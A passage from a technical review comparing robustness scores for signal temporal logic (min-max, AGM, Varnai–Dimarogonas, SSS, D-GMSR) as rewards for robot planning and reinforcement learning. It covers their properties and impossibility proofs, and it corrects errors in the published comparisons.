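"Always" applies the rules for "and" to the scores at each time step, "eventually" applies the rules for "or", and "not" reverses the sign.

Suppose three conditions score 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3. Their "and" is −0.1, because only the violated condition counts and its score is divided by three. Their "or" is 0.1. If the third condition improves to 0.1, all three scores are positive and the "and" becomes the cube root of 1.2 · 1.1 · 1.1, minus 1, or about 0.13.

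### Why the sign stays correct

Mehdipour and colleagues prove soundness one layer at a time, starting from the predicates. If every part of an "and" is positive, each factor 1 + aᵢ is greater than 1. Their product and its root are too, so the score is positive. If any part is negative, the score is a mean of numbers that are zero or negative, with at least one negative, so it is negative. The same reasoning works for "or" with the signs reversed, so each layer passes a correct sign to the layer above.

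Under AGM, the run with a margin of 0.5 at four steps and −0.25 at the fifth scores −0.05, compared with its mean of 0.35. The run at −0.2 for all five steps scores −0.2, so AGM also ranks the run with the shorter violation higher.

The AGM score can differ in sign from min-max robustness when part of a formula scores exactly zero. If one part of an "or" scores 0 and the other −0.5, the maximum is 0 but the AGM score is about −0.22. This matters little in practice, because Mehdipour and colleagues treat a score of zero as inconclusive and real-valued margins are rarely exactly zero.

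### Scores for the example traces

The next table applies AGM robustness to the two pairs of example traces and adds a two-step visit. Like the worked examples of Mehdipour and colleagues, it does not halve the margins.

| Trace | Formula | Margins | Min-max robustness | AGM robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | always | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| Flat | always | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
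| Long stay | eventually | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two-step visit | eventually | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Brief touch | eventually | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

AGM robustness breaks both ties. Mehdipour and colleagues describe its version of "eventually" as asking for satisfaction as early and for as long as possible, but only the preference for longer satisfaction follows directly from the rules. A touch at the fourth step scores the same 0.125 as a touch at the first, so arriving early helps only if the robot then stays. Like other scores that count every good step, AGM robustness also rewards staying longer when a brief visit would be enough.

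The measure still masks some changes. Under a satisfied "eventually", steps outside the region count as zero, so moving one of them from −0.5 to −0.1 leaves the score of the brief touch at 0.125. Under a violated "and", the satisfied parts count as zero, so a run that is deep inside its goal region and a run that barely reaches it get the same score if both hit the obstacle in the same way. Mehdipour and colleagues state that the slope of the score is never zero where the score is smooth. At any such point, the slope is nonzero for at least one margin, but not always for every margin.

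Every violated condition in an "and" affects the AGM score. If three conditions each score −0.5 and one improves to −0.1, the AGM score rises from −0.5 to about −0.37. Min-max robustness stays at −0.5, and its softened version with k = 10 rises by only 0.04.

A violation lowers the score less when the time window is longer, though. A margin of −1 at one step out of five gives an "always" score of −0.2, but the same violation at one step out of 100 gives −0.01. Suppose the 100-step violation is a collision, and the safety requirement is joined by "and" to a goal that the robot misses by 0.3. The learner then gains far more from approaching the goal than from avoiding the collision.

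### Whether it rewards even satisfaction

In their paper on continuous-time signals, Mehdipour and colleagues argue that "always" needs a geometric mean because such a mean is sensitive to unevenness, and a single step close to violation should significantly affect the score. The following pairs of margins show that the effect is much smaller than their argument suggests.

| Margins of the two parts | Minimum | Ordinary mean | Plain geometric mean | AGM robustness |
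|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 and 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.455 | 0.095 | 0.39 |

The first two pairs have the same sum, and AGM robustness scores the even pair only slightly higher. It ranks the third pair first, although one of that pair's conditions is almost violated. The minimum and the plain geometric mean both rank that pair last.

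The reason is the 1 that the formula adds before multiplying. A plain geometric mean falls to zero when any margin does, because one factor becomes zero. In the AGM formula, that factor only falls to 1. The score stays close to the ordinary mean, and for moderate margins it is roughly

mean − variance / (2 · (1 + mean))

where the variance is the average squared distance of the margins from their mean. For the uneven trace, the mean is 0.42 and the deduction is about 0.01.

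The slope of the score with respect to each margin aᵢ is proportional to 1 / (1 + aᵢ). Since positive scores lie between 0 and 1, the slope for the weakest part is at most twice the slope for the strongest. In the uneven trace, a small improvement at the weakest step raises the score by 0.26 times its size, compared with 0.19 at each of the other steps. Under min-max robustness, the figures are 1 and 0. Halving the margins, as the definition requires, brings the slopes even closer together.

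AGM robustness lets a learner shrink one margin almost to zero and make up for it elsewhere, as long as every margin stays positive. A designer who wants a minimum level of safety still has to require it separately, for example by tightening the threshold of the safety predicate.

The way a designer brackets the formula also affects how much a strong condition can offset weak ones. With margins of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, a single three-part "and" scores 0.32. Joining the two weak conditions first and then adding the strong one raises the score to 0.45, because the strong condition now has half the weight. Joining one weak condition to the strong one first gives 0.26. The three formulas are logically equivalent, and min-max robustness scores all of them 0.1.

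### Losing the ceiling

Under min-max robustness, a part with a bounded margin limits the score of the whole "and" formula. AGM robustness removes this protection, because a larger margin in any part raises the score of a satisfied formula. For example, the runner's speed must exceed 0.5 metres per second and its height must stay between 0.7 and 1.3 metres. Suppose speed can range from 0 to 5 metres per second and height from 0 to 2 metres. Both scores below use rescaled and halved margins.

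| Speed | Height | Min-max robustness | AGM robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.005 | 0.47 |

The height band caps the min-max score at 0.15, but the AGM score keeps rising until the runner reaches its top speed. The learner therefore has a reason to seek extra margin even in a formula where the min-max score gave it none. The only limit is the range the designer assumed when rescaling.

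In the last row, a runner one centimetre below the upper height limit scores almost as high as one in the middle of the band. The band consists of two predicates, one for each limit, and as the distance to one limit shrinks, the distance to the other grows by the same amount. The minimum depends only on the nearer limit, but AGM robustness nearly averages the two distances, so it changes little across the band. It is still highest in the middle, but gives the runner only a weak incentive to move there.

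Clipping each margin at a value considered sufficient before applying the AGM rules restores a ceiling without affecting soundness. It also limits compensation, since no part can contribute more than that value.

A large AGM score also doesn't guarantee that a run can tolerate a large disturbance. Mehdipour and colleagues write that a run still satisfies its formula under any disturbance up to the size of its score. This is true for a single "eventually" over a predicate, because a mean of positive parts can't exceed the largest margin, but it is false for "always". The uneven trace scores 0.41, yet a disturbance of just over 0.1 at its last step makes it violate the formula.

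### The jump at the boundary

The score of an "and" jumps when one of its parts crosses zero, because the score switches from the first rule to the second. In the five-step "always" requirement below, the margin is 0.5 at each of the first four steps, and only the margin at the fifth step changes.

| Fifth margin | Min-max robustness | AGM robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
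| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.002 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.10 |

As the fifth margin falls towards zero, the score approaches 0.38. When the margin reaches zero, the score drops to 0, because no part is negative and the positive parts no longer count. This contradicts a proposition in the paper by Mehdipour and colleagues, that a formula scores 0 only if all its parts do. Their continuous-time paper omits this claim.

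The score for "eventually" can jump too. If a robot is 0.5 outside its region at three steps and 0.01 outside at the fourth, its score is about −0.36. If it is instead 0.01 inside at the fourth step, the score is just above zero.

A method that follows the slope can't detect the jump, because the slope describes only small changes on one side of the boundary. Mehdipour and colleagues therefore use versions of gradient ascent designed for non-smooth functions, with steps that shrink over time. For a reinforcement learner that compares the scores of whole runs, the jump acts as a bonus for satisfying the formula.

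The size of this bonus depends on the other four margins, not on a choice by the designer. It is 0.38 when each of them is 0.5, but only 0.08 when each is 0.1. A narrow failure therefore lowers robustness more in a run that is otherwise good. Once a requirement is violated, a deeper violation lowers robustness only a little further, as the last two rows of the table show.

AGM robustness can make a learner prefer an unreliable policy because it penalises brief, deep violations only lightly. Suppose a careful policy has a margin of 0.25 at all five steps in every run. A reckless policy has a margin of 0.5 throughout in 70% of its runs, but drops to −0.5 at one step in the other 30%. Average min-max robustness is higher for the careful policy (0.25 against 0.20), while average AGM robustness is higher for the reckless one (0.32 against 0.25).

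### Planned paths

Mehdipour and colleagues tested AGM robustness by planning paths for simulated robots. They started from a random sequence of controls and improved it by gradient ascent for at most 300 iterations. They gave energy use no weight, so they optimized only robustness. In all three tasks, the robot had to visit one region and then another, each within its own time window.

| Task | Visits in the comparison plan | Visits in the AGM plan |
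|---|---|---|
| 15 steps, exact min-max optimiser | step 10, then step 15 | first region at steps 9 and 10 |
| 10 steps, softened min-max score | step 4, then step 10 | steps 3 and 4, then steps 8 to 10 |
| 10 steps without an obstacle, softened min-max score | step 3, then step 6 | steps 3 and 4, then steps 7 to 9 |

The AGM plans stay longer because every extra step inside a region raises the AGM score.

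The first comparison changes the optimiser and the robot model as well as the score. The exact optimiser needs linear equations of motion, so Mehdipour and colleagues gave it a simplified model of the robot. Gradient ascent used the original model, in which the robot steers by turning. This difference may partly explain why they found the AGM path smoother. The second comparison better isolates the effect of the score because both plans came from gradient ascent on the same robot.

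The third task is the noise test mentioned earlier, in which the plan based on the softened score failed in 58% of runs. The robot could move up to 1.5 units in each direction per step and had to reach the first region by step 5 and the second between steps 6 and 10. Over 100 simulations with noise, the AGM plan failed in an average of 41%.

A gap of 17 percentage points is probably not due to chance if each plan had 100 runs. The AGM plan likely did better because a longer stay protects against brief disturbances. But it still failed in two out of every five runs, and the paper combines several noise levels without listing them.

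The experiment tested optimised plans rather than learned policies. The planner fixed every control in advance, so the robot could not correct its course when noise pushed it away, and the errors accumulated. A reinforcement learner trains under noise and chooses each action after observing where it is, so it might fail less often under either score, and the difference between the two scores could be smaller or larger. The experiment also did not test a plan made from a formula that explicitly required a stay of two or three steps, which could have provided the same protection without changing the score.

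### Continuous time

A robot can avoid an obstacle at every sampled moment and still pass through it between two samples. Mehdipour and colleagues therefore extended the score to signals that have a value at every instant. The rules for "and" and "or" stay the same, and integrals replace the means over time. For a satisfied "always" from time a to time b, the score is

exp( (1/(b − a)) · ∫ₐᵇ ln(1 + η(τ)) dτ ) − 1

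where η(τ) is the score of the inner formula at time τ. Taking logarithms turns the product in the original rule into a sum, which the integral then extends to continuous time. For a satisfied "eventually", the score is the integral of the positive part of η, divided by b − a.

One example compares two systems that must exceed 1.2 at some point. Both peak at 1.5, so both have a min-max robustness of 0.3. The first is above 1.2 only for a moment and gets a much lower AGM score than the second. Sampling the first system fewer than 15 times per second would miss its peak.

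They also used the score to search for faults in a simulated automatic transmission, which had to keep engine speed at or below 4,000 rpm and road speed at or below 100 for 30 seconds. The search could change the throttle every five seconds.

| Search result | Score minimised | Time | Score evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First violation | min-max | 23 seconds | 35 |
| First violation | AGM | 27 seconds | 56 |
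| Lowest score | min-max | 49 seconds | 107 |
| Lowest score | AGM | 54 seconds | 138 |

According to Mehdipour and colleagues, AGM robustness did not find a violation faster, but its final run broke both limits more severely over the whole period, which they considered its benefit. In the min-max search, worsening the speed violation had little effect on the score, because the rpm margin was numerically much larger and alone determined it. Mehdipour and colleagues did not rescale the margins for min-max robustness, so part of the difference comes from units.

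In another test, a planner maximising AGM robustness controlled two simulated vehicles that had to visit separate regions between 5 and 15 seconds and then meet in a third between 15 and 20 seconds. Although the formula required only a momentary visit to the separate regions, the first vehicle stayed in its region from 7.35 to 12.9 seconds and the second from 8.9 to 14.2. Both still reached the third region in time, at about 16.4 seconds. When the planner also had to avoid an obstacle, they arrived at 18.2 and 17.1 seconds and did not reach the centre of the region.

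### Time window temporal logic

Ahmad's (2026) doctoral dissertation at Boston University, *Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control*, adds min-max and AGM robustness scores to time window temporal logic, which previously had only true/false rules. The logic describes tasks as sequences, such as "hold position in region A for four steps, then in region B for four steps", with a time window for each part.

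The AGM version builds on the rules for "and" and "or". It scores "hold" like "always" over the required number of steps. For "within a window", it applies "or" across every possible starting time. For "first one task, then another", it applies "and" to the two tasks at every possible handover time, then "or" to the results. Ahmad proves that the score remains sound.

One example requires a signal to stay at or above 4 for six steps within a window of ten. Two traces have the same min-max robustness, 0.099, but their AGM scores are 0.061 and 0.010. The trace with the higher AGM score satisfies the condition by a wider margin at most steps.

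Because the AGM score averages over starting times, a learner would gain by continuing to hold the condition long after it has finished the task. Suppose a run has a margin of 0.5 at every step of this window. The window contains 11 possible starting times, but only the first five leave enough time to finish the hold. The run therefore scores 5 · 0.5 / 11, or about 0.23, even though it holds the condition throughout. A run with the same margin that holds the condition for only the required time, from the start of the window, scores about 0.045.

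Ahmad also shows how to bound the AGM score of an unfinished run, for this logic and for STL. The lower bound assumes the worst possible margins for the rest of the run, and the upper bound assumes the best. For STL, the method updates the bounds as each reading arrives, without recalculating them from the whole history.

A path planner in the dissertation uses these bounds for STL tasks. It builds a tree of possible motions and extends the branches that look most promising. In one task, a wheeled robot had to visit two regions in turn and avoid an obstacle between them. The planner found a satisfying path with both versions of AGM robustness but not with min-max robustness. Since the two scores almost always agree on which runs satisfy a formula, the advantage must come from how AGM robustness guided the search.

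Ahmad attributes the success to compensation, since large margins in the target regions could make up for a small clearance near the obstacle. This trade helps a planner find a first solution, but a designer who cares about clearance may not want it in the final path.

The planner's reported AGM scores, about 0.93 to 0.95, cannot come from the standard definition. The first target region is one metre wide in a four-metre workspace, so after its margins are rescaled and halved, reaching it can score at most 0.125. Even a perfect score for avoiding the obstacle could not raise the whole formula's score to 0.93. The planner must have used a different scale, so its scores are not comparable with the others in this section.

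The dissertation also presents AGM robustness as a way to speed up reinforcement learning. However, the reward in its learning chapter uses the min-max score for time window temporal logic, so the faster learning reported there is not evidence for this claim.

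## Properties that a score for "and" cannot combine

AGM robustness keeps the sign of a score correct and gives credit for every time step, but it jumps when a margin crosses zero. Varnai and Dimarogonas examined whether a better formula could avoid such faults when the score is used as a reward. They proved that some desirable properties cannot all hold at once, so every replacement for min-max robustness lacks at least one of them.

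### Why "and" fixes the other operators

A designer who wants a new score only has to choose a rule for "and". "Not" reverses the sign of a score. "φ or ψ" means the same as "not (not φ and not ψ)", so its score comes from reversing the signs of the parts, applying the rule for "and", and reversing the sign of the result. For example, if the rule for "and" is the minimum and the parts score 0.3 and −0.2, the score for "or" is −min(−0.3, 0.2) = 0.3, the maximum of the two. "Always" is an "and" over time steps, and "eventually" is an "or" over time steps.

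Any fault in the rule for "and" therefore also appears in "always", and its mirror image appears in "or" and "eventually".

### What each property means for a learner

Varnai and Dimarogonas list six properties that they want from the rule:

- Soundness: the sign of the score shows whether every part holds. Every successful run then earns more than every failed one.
- Idempotence: if all the parts are equal, the score equals their common value. The reward then doesn't depend on how many conditions or time steps the formula contains. They pair this with commutativity, which means that the order of the parts makes no difference.
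- Smoothness: the score has a slope everywhere, and the slope changes without jumps. A small change in behaviour then changes the direction of improvement only slightly.
- Shadow-lifting: if all the parts are equal and not zero, improving any one of them raises the score. The learner then gets credit for partial progress.
- Min/max boundedness: the score is never below the lowest part or above the highest.
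- Scale-invariance: multiplying every part by the same positive number multiplies the score by that number. Switching from metres to centimetres then leaves the ranking of runs unchanged.

AGM robustness is not scale-invariant. Margins of 0.1 and 0.5 score 0.28, but multiplying both by ten gives a score of 2.46 instead of 2.8. Scale-invariance doesn't help with a formula that mixes metres and degrees, because changing one unit rescales only some of the margins.

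Smoothness and idempotence together determine how much the score rises when only one part improves. If m parts with equal scores all rise by the same small amount, idempotence makes the overall score rise by that amount too. The parts are interchangeable, so each contributes 1/m of the rise. In an "always" over 100 steps with equal scores, a small improvement at one step therefore raises the overall score by only a hundredth as much.

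Shadow-lifting also explains why the AGM score depended on how the designer bracketed the formula. If brackets made no difference, a formula with parts scoring 1, 1 and 1.01 would get the same score as one with parts scoring 1, 1.01 and 1.01, because combining the two equal parts first would reduce both to 1 and 1.01. But shadow-lifting requires the second formula to score higher, since one of its parts is 1.01 instead of 1.

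### Why soundness, idempotence and smoothness conflict

No rule for "and" can be sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere. The proof by Varnai and Dimarogonas needs only two parts:

1. Set the first part to zero and the second to any positive number. If the first part falls slightly, the formula fails and the score must be negative. If it rises slightly, the formula holds and the score must be positive. A smooth score has no jumps, so it must be exactly zero in between.
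2. The score therefore stays at zero while the second part shrinks towards zero, which means that its slope with respect to the second part is zero at the point where both parts are zero.
3. By the same argument with the parts exchanged, the slope with respect to the first part is also zero there.
4. Now raise both parts from zero to a tiny number ε. Since both slopes are zero, a smooth score rises by much less than ε.
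5. Idempotence requires the score to be exactly ε, which is a contradiction.

Min-max robustness avoids the contradiction because it is not smooth where parts tie, and AGM robustness avoids it because it is discontinuous. The ordinary mean is idempotent and smooth but not sound. Log-sum-exp is smooth but neither sound nor idempotent, which is why five margins of 0.1 scored −0.061 at k = 10.

Varnai and Dimarogonas respond by weakening the smoothness requirement. A weakly smooth score has no jumps, and its slope changes continuously wherever a single part is lowest. It may have corners where two or more parts tie for lowest.

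They mark min-max robustness as failing even this weaker requirement, but it passes by their own definition. When a single part is lowest, the minimum equals that part and still does after small changes, so the slope is constant. Min-max robustness therefore has five of the six properties and lacks only shadow-lifting.

### Why the six properties penalise some improvements

A score that has shadow-lifting and the other five properties cannot be monotone, meaning that improving one part sometimes lowers the overall score.

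Suppose one part of an "and" has a margin of 1 and the other has a margin close to zero. Soundness and continuity make the score zero when the lower margin is zero. Boundedness keeps the score from falling below the lower margin, so the score's slope at zero is at least 1 on the positive side and at most 1 on the negative side. Weak smoothness requires the two slopes to match, so both are exactly 1, and margins of −0.001 and 1 must score almost exactly −0.001.

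Scale-invariance then lets us multiply the margins and the score by 1,000, so margins of −1 and 1,000 must score about −1. By idempotence, margins of −1 and −1 also score −1, and shadow-lifting makes the score rise when one margin begins to improve. The score must therefore fall again before that margin reaches 1,000.

### The score by Varnai and Dimarogonas

Their own rule has all six properties. Let a₀ be the lowest part, and for each part aᵢ let rᵢ = (aᵢ − a₀) / a₀. The score is

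a₀ · Σ e^((1+ν)·rᵢ) / Σ e^(ν·rᵢ) if a₀ is negative

Σ aᵢ · e^(−ν·rᵢ) / Σ e^(−ν·rᵢ) if a₀ is positive

and zero if a₀ is zero. Both formulas are averages in which a part counts for less the further it is above the lowest one. The designer chooses the positive number ν, and a larger value brings the score closer to the minimum. Varnai and Dimarogonas used ν = 3 in their experiment.

The table holds one margin at −1 and improves the other.

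| Other margin | Min-max robustness | AGM robustness | New score, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.9 | −1 | −0.95 | −0.960 |
| −0.63 | −1 | −0.815 | −0.923 |
| −0.5 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.928 |
| 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.970 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.998 |

The new score peaks when the other condition's margin is about −0.63, where that condition still fails. A learner that then meets the condition gets less reward.

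With two parts the loss is small, but it grows with the number of parts. Suppose a safety limit must hold for ten steps. A run with a margin of −1 at one step and −0.4 at the other nine scores −0.73. If the margin at the other nine steps is +1 instead, the run scores −0.98. The new score therefore gives the learner a higher reward for breaking the limit at every step than for breaking it once. Min-max robustness would score both runs −1.

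The same problem occurs in reverse for "eventually", where a robot can score higher by leaving the region than by staying in it. A robot that reaches a margin of 0.5 at one step and stays in the region with a margin of 0.3 for the next three scores 0.42. If it instead spends those three steps outside the region with a margin of -0.5, it scores almost 0.50.

For satisfied formulas, the decline is useful because it restores the upper limit on the score that AGM robustness removes. For example, the runner's speed must exceed 0.5 while its height stays between 0.7 and 1.3. At a height of 1.0, the new score peaks at 0.316 when the speed is about 0.92, then falls back to 0.300 at a speed of 5. The learner therefore has a slight incentive to exceed the required speed, but none to run as fast as it can.

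### The two-region experiment

Varnai and Dimarogonas also tested AGM robustness in their experiment with the robot that had to keep revisiting two regions. Each run lasted ten seconds, and the robot's top speed was 1 unit per second. The learner had to reach a robustness of at least 0.05 with as little control effort as possible.

With that margin, the trip between the regions is 1.11 units long, slightly more than the robot can travel in one second. This makes one of two candidate solutions infeasible, and a learner that settles on it stays stuck nearby.

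A feedback controller could guide the learning algorithm by pushing the robot towards the regions on a schedule. Varnai and Dimarogonas ran the algorithm 25 times with each score under no guidance, weak guidance and strong guidance. The table gives the share of runs that found a feasible solution.

| Score | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max robustness | 84% | 100% | 100% |
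| AGM robustness | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| New score, ν = 3 | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Without guidance, min-max robustness succeeded in 21 runs and the new score in 15, a gap that could be due to chance. Under weak guidance, AGM robustness succeeded in 7 runs and the others in 25, which is far too large a difference to be due to chance.

Varnai and Dimarogonas offer two explanations for the AGM results but tested neither. One is that their learning algorithm performs poorly when the score jumps. The algorithm penalised negative robustness, so a jump from zero to a positive value should have mattered little. But under "eventually", the AGM score jumps from clearly negative to just above zero when the robot first enters a region, and that jump would have affected learning.

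Their other explanation is that AGM robustness gives too much reward for improving single parts. In the table of margins above, meeting one of two conditions halves the AGM penalty, while the new score never rises by more than 8%. With AGM, a learner could therefore earn a lot by moving towards the infeasible solution before discovering that it cannot reach it. Varnai and Dimarogonas suggest that their score makes the parts rise more or less together. They also suggest changing ν during training, but did not try it.

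Their paper misprints the AGM rule for violated formulas, so that it averages the positive parts instead of the negative ones. Under the printed rule, a violated "and" could never score below zero, so the learner would have had no penalty to reduce. The experiment therefore probably used the correct rule.

### Giving up soundness on purpose

In *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning*, Singh and Saha (2022) instead used a score that is smooth and idempotent, so it can't be sound. They designed this score, Smoothened-Summation-Subtraction (SSS), only for generating rewards.

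SSS starts from an exact formula for the minimum of two numbers, which is their sum minus the gap between them, divided by 2. Singh and Saha extend this to m parts by subtracting the gap δ between the highest and the lowest part from the sum of all the parts and dividing by m. They then weaken the penalty for small gaps:

(a₁ + … + aₘ − δ · erf(μ·δ)) / m

Here erf is the error function, which rises from 0 at zero towards 1, and μ is a constant set to 0.3. Before division by m, the penalty is 0.08 for a gap of 0.5 and 1.21 for a gap of 2. The gap has corners where two parts tie for highest or lowest, so a log-sum-exp approximation replaces it. The approximation is sharp enough that idempotence still holds almost exactly.

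The score is the mean of the parts minus a penalty for unevenness, so it lies between the minimum and the mean. *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications* (Singh and Saha, 2025) describes this as a compromise between the compensation that a mean allows and the masking that a minimum causes.

They illustrate the idea with a simulated one-legged hopping robot. At the start of a run, its margins for forward movement, height and body angle are −0.44, 0.52 and 0.90. The sum is 0.98 and the gap is 1.34, so the penalty is 1.34 · erf(0.402), or about 0.58. The score is

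(0.98 − 0.58) / 3 ≈ +0.13

even though the robot violates one of the three conditions. Singh and Saha report −0.12 for this state and present it as a case in which SSS gives the correct sign. Their figure matches the formula without the error function, which gives (0.98 − 1.34) / 3.

The slope of SSS at this state is still useful because it is steepest for the violated condition. A small improvement in that condition raises the score by 0.61 times the improvement, compared with 0.33 for the middle condition and 0.06 for the highest. Under the mean, all three figures would be 0.33.

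The score is also non-monotone, which Singh and Saha do not mention. Once the gap exceeds about 1.8, raising the highest margin lowers the score, because the penalty grows faster than the sum. With one margin at 0.2, SSS is 0.60 when the other is 2 and 0.28 when the other is 5.2. When a formula joins a speed requirement to a bounded safety requirement, this decline discourages the learner from increasing its speed indefinitely. Where the decline begins depends on the units, because SSS is not scale-invariant.

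The penalty limits only the highest part, so two large margins can together outweigh a serious violation. For example, margins of −1, 5 and 5 score 1.02. Many small margins can do the same. An "always" over 20 steps has a positive score, 0.025, when the margin is −1 at one step and 0.1 at the other 19.

### Whether a reward needs soundness

Singh and Saha argue that a learner doesn't need the sign of the score. If a requirement is too strict to satisfy, the learner may still converge to good behaviour while its robustness stays negative. With a relaxed version of the requirement, it could learn the same behaviour and receive positive robustness.

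When episodes have a fixed length, the sign of the reward doesn't matter by itself, because subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The sign does matter if episodes can end early, because a learner whose reward is negative at every step can gain by ending the episode quickly, for example by falling over.

Soundness also guarantees that every run that satisfies the formula scores higher than every run that violates it, which the argument does not address. Under SSS, the hopping robot at its starting state scores 0.13, while a robot with a margin of 0.1 on all three conditions scores 0.10. A learner that could choose between these states would get more reward by violating the formula.

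Singh and Saha prove a weaker guarantee that they call aggregate soundness. SSS is positive if every part is positive, and negative if the parts sum to less than zero. When some parts are negative but the sum is positive, the score can have either sign. The guarantee therefore does not cover violations that are outweighed by large margins in other parts, which is also when a mean misleads the learner. Their trained controllers nevertheless met the safety requirements in nearly all test runs.

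### Errors in the published comparisons

Varnai and Dimarogonas list AGM robustness as min/max bounded, but Singh and Saha say that it can fall below the lowest part, and they report a value of −2.01 for the hopping robot's starting state.

The definition shows that Varnai and Dimarogonas are right. When an "and" is satisfied, the geometric mean of the numbers 1 + aᵢ lies between the smallest and largest of them, so subtracting 1 gives a score between the lowest and highest parts. When it is violated, the score is a mean in which positive parts count as zero. Each number in that mean is at least the lowest part and at most the part it replaces, so this score also lies between the lowest and highest parts. The hopping robot's state scores −0.44 / 3, or about −0.15. A score of −2.01 is impossible under Singh and Saha's own definition, which limits AGM robustness to between −1 and 1.

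Singh and Saha also describe log-sum-exp as bounded but not shadow-lifting, when it is shadow-lifting but not bounded. As the earlier examples showed, the softened minimum can fall below the true one, and it rises when any one of several tied parts improves. Once the parts differ, the effect of improving a larger one shrinks quickly, which is probably why they describe the measure as not shadow-lifting.

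### Generalised-mean scores

Uzun, Elango and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures*, give up exact idempotence instead. Their score, D-GMSR, is sound and smooth. With equal weights and its simplest settings, an "and" of m parts scores

(εᵐ + a₁² · … · aₘ²)^(1/(2m)) − √ε if every part is positive

√ε − √(ε + (n₁² + … + nₘ²) / m) otherwise

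where nᵢ is aᵢ if that part is negative and 0 if it isn't, and ε is a tiny positive number.

Apart from ε, the score of a satisfied "and" is the geometric mean of its parts, without the 1 that the AGM formula adds to each. The score of a violated "and" is minus the root-mean-square of its violations, which is the square root of the average of their squares. If one step out of 100 has a margin of −1, the score is −0.1, compared with −0.01 under AGM, so long time windows dilute a violation less.

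Uzun and colleagues used ε = 10⁻⁸ in their examples, so equal margins of 0.1 score 0.0999. That loss of idempotence is negligible, but near zero the score is clearly not idempotent, as the impossibility proof requires, and two margins of 0.0001 score only about 0.00002.

The smoothness is also less helpful than it sounds, because the slope can change so quickly that the change is effectively a jump for a method that follows the slope. When one margin is 1 and the other is 0, the slope with respect to the second margin is 0. When the second margin rises to 10⁻⁸, the slope is about 3,000.

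A planner solved a small problem with D-GMSR but failed with the smoothed score of Gilpin and colleagues, which is close to the minimum and maximum. A vehicle had to travel between two fixed points in eight steps of at most 1.5 units each and visit a circular region on the way. In the initial plan, the second of its nine positions was closest to the circle. With the smoothed score, the planner moved only that position, which could not reach the circle because it was one step from the start. With D-GMSR, the planner moved the other positions towards the circle too, and one of them reached it. Masking made the planner fail on this problem, but only slowed learning in the two-region experiment. Uzun and colleagues also planned a quadrotor flight and a rocket landing, but they did not train a reinforcement learner on D-GMSR.

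*Generalized Mean Robustness for Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2024) defines a family of scores using power means, which raise the parts' scores to a chosen power, average them and take the corresponding root. The family includes many earlier scores, and its parameters control how conservative the result is. The proof by Varnai and Dimarogonas applies to every rule for "and", so no choice of parameters can make a score in the family sound, idempotent and smooth all at once.

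An earlier extension, *Specifying User Preferences Using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2021), lets the designer weight the parts of a formula and the time steps. The weights change the score but not which runs satisfy the formula. Unequal weights break commutativity by design, since swapping an important part with an unimportant one changes the score.

The following table compares the scores, with the corrections above. "Nearly" means that the property fails only by an amount that shrinks with ε.

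| Score for "and" | Sound | Idempotent | Smooth | Shadow-lifting | Bounded | Scale-invariant | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | yes | yes | weakly | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Ordinary mean | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Log-sum-exp | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| AGM | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | yes | yes | weakly | yes | yes | yes | no |
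| SSS | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| D-GMSR | yes | nearly | yes, but very steep | yes | nearly | nearly | yes |

Two scores with the same entry can still reward a learner very differently, as the example traces and the hopping robot's starting state show.

| Score | Uneven trace | Flat trace | Long stay | Brief touch | Hopping robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.44 |
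| AGM | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.125 | −0.15 |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas, ν = 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.44 |
| SSS, μ = 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.17 | +0.13 |
| D-GMSR | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The score by Varnai and Dimarogonas is shadow-lifting, but it matches min-max robustness to two decimal places in every column. Shadow-lifting describes a score's behavior only when the parts are equal, and in these examples they are either equal throughout or far apart. Shadow-lifting alone is not enough for a designer who wants credit for every time step.

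SSS gives the brief touch a negative score even though the touch satisfies "eventually", so a learner has to stay in or near the region to earn a positive reward. That suits a walking robot that should keep moving forward, but not a task that needs only a brief visit. D-GMSR also scores the long stay higher, but the designer can reduce the difference by raising the power p in its mean. With p set to 5 instead of 1, the brief touch scores 0.44.

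## What trained controllers did under each score

The most direct evidence on how these scores work as rewards comes from Singh and Saha, who trained the same simulated robots on five scores and presented the results at the AAAI conference in 2023. They added tests of longer training and of different thresholds in a longer version, dated August 2025 and accepted by the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* that October.

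### Robots, formulas and measures

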